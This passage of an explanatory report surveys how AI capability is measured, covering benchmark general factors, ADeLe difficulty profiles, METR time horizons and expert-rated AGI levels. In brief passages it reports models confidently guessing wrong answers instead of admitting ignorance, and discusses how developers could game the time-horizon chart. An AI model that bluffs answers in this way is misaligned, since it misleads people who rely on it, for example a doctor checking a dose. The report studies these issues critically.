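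Ho and colleagues say they treated capability as one-dimensional mainly for simplicity, to see whether such a model would be informative. They do not believe it is one-dimensional, and one of their sections is headed "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number". They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model's answers had changed.

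### How much one number captures

Zhu's study gives some of the best evidence for a single number. It uses a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. The main sample was 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. That is about what one would expect from a single factor, since the formula above gives 81% for twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79.

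Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis, and the one about release date narrowly failed. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so part of the general factor may just reflect when models were released. Zhu predicted that removing the part of each score that release date could predict would lower the first factor's share of common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 0.1-point miss means very little because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once per setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

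Zhu's other failed prediction was that four "economic" benchmarks would form a factor of their own. These benchmarks stand in for paid professional work and for jobs that require many steps with tools. They formed a separate factor only when Zhu extracted three factors, but the rule chosen in advance supported just one. This suggests that a model's scores on professional work and on exams mostly reflect the same thing.

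However, using more factors improved prediction slightly. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven was already a good summary, explaining 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks. This advantage held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

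### Evidence for more than one dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Greg Burnham, looks at what remains after removing the general component. Using much of the data behind the ECI, Burnham found that the first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was only borderline statistically significant. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use by agents, and negative weights on tests of video, physical reasoning from images and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues describe the pattern as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

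Burnham suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall scores, while the advantage in software remained.

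Kearns tried to separate an AI model's size from its abilities, using scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's *structured capabilities model*, size affects several capabilities, which affect scores along an S-shaped curve. Under this model, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

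The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from the term for size. When Kearns fitted a version with the curve but no term for size, the factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The structured model predicted hidden tasks with less error than a rival based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47 on average), but a difference that large could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.64$). A simpler calculation gives better evidence that size explains some of the agreement between tests, but far from all of it. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

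Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a single number in *ReLE*. They tested 304 commercial and open-source models in Chinese, divided the results into 22 dimensions, and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between them. If every pair correlated at that level, the first component would account for about 29% of the variance, compared with almost 80% in Zhu's data.

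Fang and colleagues then ranked the models under three sets of weights, which favoured general language, professional knowledge or reasoning. The average model's rank changed by up to 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on two older Chinese benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first under the general language weights and 12th under the reasoning weights. Eleven places is less than 4% of a table of 304 models, so changing the weights would rarely make a weak model look strong, but it would often change which model a buyer picked from the top.

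The low correlations may partly reflect how the researchers scored the tests. Models trained as agents scored 74.8 on tool use, against 62.4 for commercial models. Fang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to format, because the specialised models had trained on the exact format the test required for tool calls. A general model could lose marks for being wordy even if it understood the task. Random error from testing on a sample of questions seems less important, because the average change in rank fell only to 10.8 when the researchers gave 50 models the full set.

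### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models can reverse the result. In the table of five hypothetical models, all the correlations are 0.7, but they all become −0.5 if an analyst drops the two weakest models and keeps A, B and C. The general factor came from the gap between strong and weak models, and among the strong ones, those better at coding tend to be worse at mathematics. The effect may be less dramatic in real data, but a study that includes models of very different sizes or ages will usually find a stronger general factor than one that compares close rivals. Zhu therefore recommends that buyers compare models released at around the same time.

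The choice of tests matters too. Zhu analysed twelve popular benchmarks, while *ReLE* covers subjects such as medicine, finance and law, and nearly half of its questions were new. Developers may train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make those scores rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Fang and colleagues found signs of this. By their count, 41% of models did well on standard benchmarks but badly on specialised professional tasks. This fits Burnham's contingent world, although the specialised tasks might simply be harder.

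Even with the same data, researchers must decide how many factors to keep. A common rule, *parallel analysis*, keeps a factor only if it is larger than expected from random data of the same shape. Zhu kept one factor under this rule and Kearns kept five. A small sample can, however, hide a modest second factor. With only 96 configurations, Zhu's second factor needed a size of 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, but it reached 0.91. Maimon and colleagues (2026) used other rules and kept eight factors from 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

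Rescaling the scores with an S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's study, but a similar transformation in Zhu's study raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Because the effect is so unpredictable, it would be unwise to rely much on any exact percentage. It seems safer to say that common benchmarks share a large general factor across a broad range of models, and that this factor is less useful for comparing models of similar strength.

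### A general factor does not make a model general

All five models in the hypothetical table are bad at reading clocks, and the best scores 30. If each had scored 60 points higher on that test, the general factor would be the same, because standardising the scores removes each test's average. The factor shows that a model which beats another at coding will probably also beat it at reading clocks, but not whether either model can read a clock.

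Generality is a property of one system, while a general factor describes differences across a population of models. A population can have a strong general factor even if every model shares a serious weakness. A total score can also hide differences between models. Models A, B and C have the same score on the first component, although each is best at a different test.

Epoch's scores for separate subjects show some of this unevenness. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score. These scores still only compare models with one another. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170, not that it is better at mathematics than at software by any human standard. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised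 model may be very capable in its own field but get a low ECI score.

Artificial Analysis has found much larger differences in how models behave when they don't know something. Its Intelligence Index combines nine sets of tests, and Fable 5.2 leads it with 65, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). The firm also runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, and reports how often each model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall and reported that it guessed on 59% of those questions at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon led the overall index at the time, nine points above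 Argon.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If one guesses on 4% of the rest and the other on 59%, the first will give about two false answers and the second about 24. Both get the same mark for correct answers, but a doctor looking up a drug dose would much prefer the first. The difference is partly one of propensity, because a developer can train a model to admit ignorance more often without teaching it any new facts. A capability index could therefore measure ability perfectly and still give little information about how often a model misleads people.

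The overall score also omits speed and price. O'Shei points out that Fable 5.2, which scored 65, took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average. That may be acceptable for checking software overnight but not for answering a customer.

### The case for a single number

A single number is still useful for predicting results that nobody has measured yet. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' equation explained an average of 81% of the variation in models' scores. However, those results were among the data used to fit the equation. Zhu's test is more convincing because it used hidden benchmarks, and a plain average explained 77% of the variation.

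Ho and colleagues also tried to predict METR's time horizons from their capability score. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. The score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, reached 97%, but on only about ten models. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps, at least for tasks like METR's. The check would be harder to repeat with the current index because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to its inputs, so the two would agree partly because one is used to calculate the other.

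An index can also follow progress for longer than a single benchmark can. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but Ho and colleagues expect that both would score zero on FrontierMath, while two recent models might both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande. Linking benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem, although Epoch leaves models released before 2023 out of its index because it has too little data on them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons also show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October of that year.

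A single number hides each model's strengths and weaknesses, but that matters less when measuring how fast the best models are improving overall. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

The index is less helpful for judging whether a model can do a particular job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, despite leading its index.

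Epoch addresses this kind of problem by publishing narrower indices alongside the general one, including a cybersecurity index with additional tests. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best model with downloadable weights scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That gap is more useful than any model's overall score to a security team that wants to know when attackers will be able to run a model with a given level of hacking ability on their own computers.

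## Controlled tests: placing systems on scales of task difficulty

A score of 174 on Epoch AI's index shows that Claude Fable 5.2 does better on benchmarks than earlier models, but not which tasks it can do. Several research groups have tried to find that out by rating the difficulty of tasks and looking for the level at which a system starts to fail. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. If an athlete reliably clears two metres and nothing higher, we can predict that they will fail at three metres. Knowing that they succeeded in 85% of all attempts is much less useful, because that percentage depends on how high the bar was.

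### From a success rate to a level of difficulty

The tester gives each task a difficulty, has the system attempt all of them, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The system's score is the difficulty at which the curve falls to 50%. Suppose a hypothetical system gets these results:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |

The curve crosses 50% about halfway between levels 3 and 4, so the system scores roughly 3.5. With equal numbers of tasks at each level, its average success rate is about 60%. If the tester doubles the number of tasks at levels 1 and 2, the same system's average rises to 69%, but its 50% point hardly moves.

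Testers use 50% by convention. The curve is steepest there, so they can locate that point with fewer tasks than they would need for 90% or 99%. Using 50% doesn't imply that succeeding half the time is good enough for any particular purpose. The 50% point also doesn't measure generality as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define it, because two systems with the same point can differ in how often they fail at trivial tasks.

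Epoch AI's index estimates difficulty from how other models perform, whereas the methods below use information that doesn't depend on model performance, such as a written description of what a task requires or the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

### ADeLe: rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates every test question on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and "mind modelling" (working out what other people believe or want). Five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains, which make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Each scale has a rubric that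 describes the levels from 0 (the question doesn't need this ability at all) to 5 or above, with three example questions for each level.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a logic question in which every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, and the test-taker has to say what follows about As and Es. Nothing follows, because the As could all be Ds, and therefore Es, or none of them could be Ds or Es. To see this, the test-taker has to check that both cases are possible rather than chain the statements together. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the question might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. They contrast it with a well-known test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. That test might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

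A system at level 3 in logical reasoning will therefore probably fail the question about As and Es, and a system at level 5 will probably answer it correctly. The form of the question also matters. A system that guesses among four possible answers will be right a quarter of the time, so Zhou and colleagues separately rate how hard each answer is to guess. A system may also have memorised the answer to a famous question, so they rate how unusual each question is. They also give the example of a test that combines ten simple additions and gives a mark only if all ten are right. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time would get that mark only about 60% of the time.

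The test battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, so rating all of them on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements. A language model applies the rubrics, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's. Prunty and colleagues, who use the same method, respond to the objection that it is circular for a language model to rate questions for other language models. They say that the model only applies criteria written by human experts and isn't the system under assessment. This is a fairly good answer, though a language model could still rate a trick question as easy because it has missed the trick.

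### What a profile can predict

Zhou and colleagues plot a curve for each scale, which gives a system 18 separate levels. They illustrate how to use such a profile with four abilities:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The system will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2. Someone who compared the two averages would have predicted success. Probably the clearest argument for keeping the scores in a profile separate is that a surplus in one ability doesn't make up for a shortage in another that the task needs.

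Using the same ratings, Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claimed. Some cover only part of the difficulty range for an ability, so they can't distinguish between systems whose ability falls above or below that part. Others also demand abilities that they weren't supposed to test. A model could fail a reasoning benchmark, for example, because it lacks the specialist knowledge that the questions require. Even on a sound benchmark, a score gives little information about how a system will do on a single question. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that average doesn't show how much its chance of success differed between the easiest problem and the hardest.

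Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models and found that a model's levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling. A developer can therefore raise a model's total score in at least two ways, by making it larger or by having it reason step by step, and the resulting models will have different strengths.

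Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. The program did better than predictors based on the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen before. New tasks matter most because predictions are useful only for questions a model hasn't already answered. But all of this evidence comes from benchmark questions. They describe accurate measurement on such questions as a prerequisite for assessing systems in more realistic settings, where a system might interact with a person over many exchanges.

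ADeLe's levels don't depend on other models, which makes them attractive for long-term comparisons and for regulation. Researchers have already used ADeLe to classify models under EU law.

### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues adapted this approach to help employers decide which work to give to an AI system. They started from 18 capabilities that most jobs draw on, in four families:

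- memory
- executive control, such as managing attention and pursuing a goal
- understanding objects and space
- social and communicative abilities

Each capability has a scale from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. The researchers used benchmark questions to profile six AI systems, and asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability was to their work.

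Employees were asked about their work rather than about AI because they know what their jobs involve, but their opinions of what AI can do may be wrong and will soon be out of date. When a new model comes out, an employer can keep the employees' answers and only needs to replace the data on the model.

The systems' performance varied more between capabilities than between model families, so an employer would learn more from a system's capability profile than from knowing which company made it. This is compatible with a strong general factor, because such a factor doesn't reflect weaknesses that all the models share. The jobs, however, needed a similar core of capabilities.

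Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that employees rated how much each capability matters, not what level the work requires, so a good match doesn't show that a system is good enough. Suppose an activity depends 80% on reading documents and 20% on remembering earlier meetings. A system at level 5 in reading and level 0 in memory would have a weighted average of 4 out of 5, even though it couldn't remember any earlier meetings. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to try in a pilot, much as an aptitude test can shortlist job candidates without replacing a probationary period.

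They also argue that employers should care more about whether failures are predictable than about how many there are. A weaker system that always fails on the same kind of task can be easier to use than a stronger one that fails at random, because a manager can give those tasks to a person instead of checking all of the system's work.

### A percentage for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues test for this with tasks adapted from those psychologists give to people. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that arranges abilities in levels, with a general factor at the top.

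The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. It leaves out the physical and sensory abilities in the theory, such as smell and touch. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%.

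The percentage leaves out most of what the tests found. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, a specialist and a generalist can score the same. A system that gets 50% from full marks in five domains and nothing in the rest might be excellent at mathematics but unable to see or remember anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging treats abilities as interchangeable, so a very strong domain can hide a missing one. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing long-term memories, and so gets 9 points towards AGI for its speed although it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Reynolds wrote that many models of the time did score zero on storing long-term memories, and relied instead on very long inputs or searches of outside records.

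This objection doesn't apply at the top of the scale. A system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain, so the total then describes the whole profile. The score is most misleading in the middle of the scale, where every system Hendrycks and colleagues tested falls. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that the systems tested in 2025 fail their definition because it requires human-level results in every domain. The paper praises them for specifying exactly whom the AI must match, but adds that they don't say whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

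The equal weights are also debatable. Working memory and speed together make up a fifth of the total, yet Zhou and colleagues left them out of ADeLe because they consider such concepts not very insightful for AI. Prunty and colleagues warn that memorised answers are a particular risk with tests designed for people. A model might score highly on a test of understanding other people's beliefs only because it recognises the type of puzzle.

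The published scores quickly went out of date, but in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used those that Hendrycks and colleagues had tabulated a year earlier. That paper reduces the ten domains to two dimensions and leaves vision and hearing out of both, so its two scores don't measure whether a system can process images or sound.

### METR's time horizon

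METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. It has become one of the best-known numbers in AI, partly because people find hours easier to understand than points on an index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that Epoch's index gives up this advantage to combine many benchmarks.

In the version that METR used for most of 2026, there were 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Testers timed professionals on them, typically with about four attempts per task, and combined the times of the successful attempts using the geometric mean. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, that mean is two hours. The AI agent gets the same instructions, and METR runs it six times on each task. For each agent, METR then fits this curve:

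$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

- $t$ is the time that the task takes a skilled person.
- $p(t)$ is the probability that the agent completes it.
- $\alpha$ is higher for agents that succeed more often overall.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls each time the length of the task doubles.

When $p(t)$ is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes.

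*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, published on 20 November 2026. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

### Why a 27-hour horizon doesn't cover every 27-hour job

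Charts of the time horizon circulate widely on social media, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the people who post them for often implying that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR's own guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that even an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish an 8-hour task in an hour or two.

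The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In this report's terms, the horizon measures capability in one broad kind of work and gives little information about generality.

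The tasks are also much tidier than most work. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and most have a program that can check the result. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the quality of the whole work. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so METR recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

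The November update included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

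A 50% chance of success is also far from reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Fitting METR's equation to those two points gives a $\beta$ of about 0.41, and the curve would then reach 99% at tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, since it extends the curve far beyond where it was tested. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would need many more tasks, all very short, and because a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Still, the calculation shows how much a model's time horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

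The 50% success rate that defines an agent's horizon is an average across tasks, so the agent may fail some tasks of that length however many times it tries. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the first group in advance would find GPT-5 quite dependable on those tasks. The horizon doesn't identify them, but a profile like ADeLe's could help.

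### Results on companies' own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how agents perform on research tasks inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied a lot by type of work. Agents completed 79% of jobs that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

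Those results suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours at OpenAI, far below 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. It converts models' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons, and finds that these are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes.

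The size of this gap is uncertain, because Naam's longer horizons are extrapolations from an index and METR did not measure them. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. That could matter a great deal at 80%, because if nobody can meet a quarter of the requests inside a company, no agent will reach 80% at any task length. But the direction of the result is consistent with METR's own caveats, and the 46% figure doesn't depend on any conversion. A company that wants to know how much of its work an agent can do should test the agent on that work.

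### How good a measure of difficulty is human time?

The time a task takes a person measures only one kind of difficulty. Copying out a long table takes a person hours but a computer almost no time. People understand a friend's tone of voice at once, though they may find it hard to explain how. METR excludes some of the cases where human time is most misleading by requiring that a task can't easily be split up. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

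Nguyen and Fithian checked how well the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Over most of the range, longer tasks were harder for AI, roughly as METR assumes, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty barely rose. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

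The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculates the horizons to allow for this and other problems. METR's average leaves out people who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Taking those failures into account raised horizons by 28–47%. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but it could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

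METR's own checks suggest smaller errors. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that capping tasks at 8 hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%. It also estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The trend therefore seems considerably more trustworthy than any particular model's horizon, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to set a threshold in hours.

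A developer could also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had very few tasks that took between two and four hours, many of them from cybersecurity contests. Training a model on such contests might have raised its horizon considerably without making it better at other long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in that range, and the post suggests that this may have been because Anthropic was being careful about hacking skills. If so, a safety decision would have made the model look less capable in general.

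### When the tests become too easy

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best systems get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. A method based on the 50% point becomes unreliable sooner, because locating the curve requires enough tasks that the system fails. The enlarged set that METR (2026) released in January already contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

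By March the estimates had become very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were too few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for them were guesses. From May, METR's chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

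In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction. However, METR measured the November figure on new tasks, and a model's horizon can change with the tasks used, so the comparison is only rough.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* attempts to measure how well GPT-6 Astra does without writing out any reasoning. Astra saturated 10 of the 37 benchmarks, scoring at least 98% on each, and the S-shaped curve no longer fitted well. To get a rough estimate, the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This assumption may be reasonable for a model that can't write anything down, but the resulting horizon depends partly on failures that nobody observed.

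ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, so in principle they can't saturate, but its collection of questions can, because placing a strong system on a scale requires hard enough questions. For METR, new tasks are expensive as well as hard to invent. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current rate of progress, the best model's horizon would double before one person working full-time had finished a fifth of that work.

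## Expert ratings: levels and profiles for AI systems

Good tests are expensive to build, and the best systems soon become too capable for them. Tests also don't measure some things that matter to a regulator, such as how much an agent can change with its tools. Several groups have therefore written descriptions of levels and had experts decide which description fits each system. Experts can rate almost any property this way, but the results depend on their judgement.

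### Levels of AGI

The best-known early scheme is "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position*, taking the car industry's levels of driving automation as a precedent. Their grid combines six levels of performance with two kinds of scope, narrow and general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
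| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
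| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system's level is the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the best language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as "Emerging AGI".

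They called their placements approximate and declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high. The threshold can change a model's rating a lot. Suppose a model is Expert at 60% of tasks, Competent at 35% and Emerging at the last 5%. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means at least 90%, and an Emerging AGI if it means at least 99%.

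In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's impact well requires knowing how general it is. The grid puts AlphaGo, which plays one board game, in the same column as Siri, which handles many kinds of request. This criticism of the grid is fair, but it applies less to the thinking behind it. Morris and colleagues also treat generality as a matter of degree, defining it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. They recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels behind each overall rating.

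Their scheme has a separate scale for autonomy. It runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes the higher levels feasible, but a designer can still choose a lower one.

Morris and colleagues suggest that higher performance could reduce some risks and increase others. An Expert AGI would probably make fewer mistakes than a Competent one, but it could put more people out of work. A single level for the whole system also doesn't show which skills it gained first. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it gained strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

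Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) replaces the earlier framework's assigned levels with tests. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). A system would take private tests of each faculty, and its score would be the percentage of a human sample that it beats.

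That sample consists of adults with at least a secondary education, whether or not they have the particular skill, which could make the standard much easier to meet. If one adult in ten can program, a system that beats everyone except the programmers reaches the 90th percentile of the sample, even though it is worse than every programmer.

So far the framework is mainly a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of hypothetical systems and think good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that announced the framework, invited researchers to a hackathon to help build the evaluations.

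### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, has rated real systems on nine scales called the AI Capability Indicators. It released a trial version on 3 June 2025 and says more than 50 experts spent five years on the work. The scales cover language; creativity; problem solving; critical thinking and metacognition; memory, knowledge and learning; social interaction; vision; the handling of objects; and the intelligence of robots.

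Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers tasks that existing AI has largely solved, and level 5 means performance equal to that of humans in real conditions, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. The experts drew on formal tests, benchmark results, their own judgement and peer review.

The language scale, by Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro, combines six dimensions. Its descriptions of levels 3 and 4 differ on all of them:

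| Dimension | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Reliably interprets and produces correct meanings | Also interprets context appropriately |
| Modality (such as text or speech) | Handles most modalities | Handles all of them |
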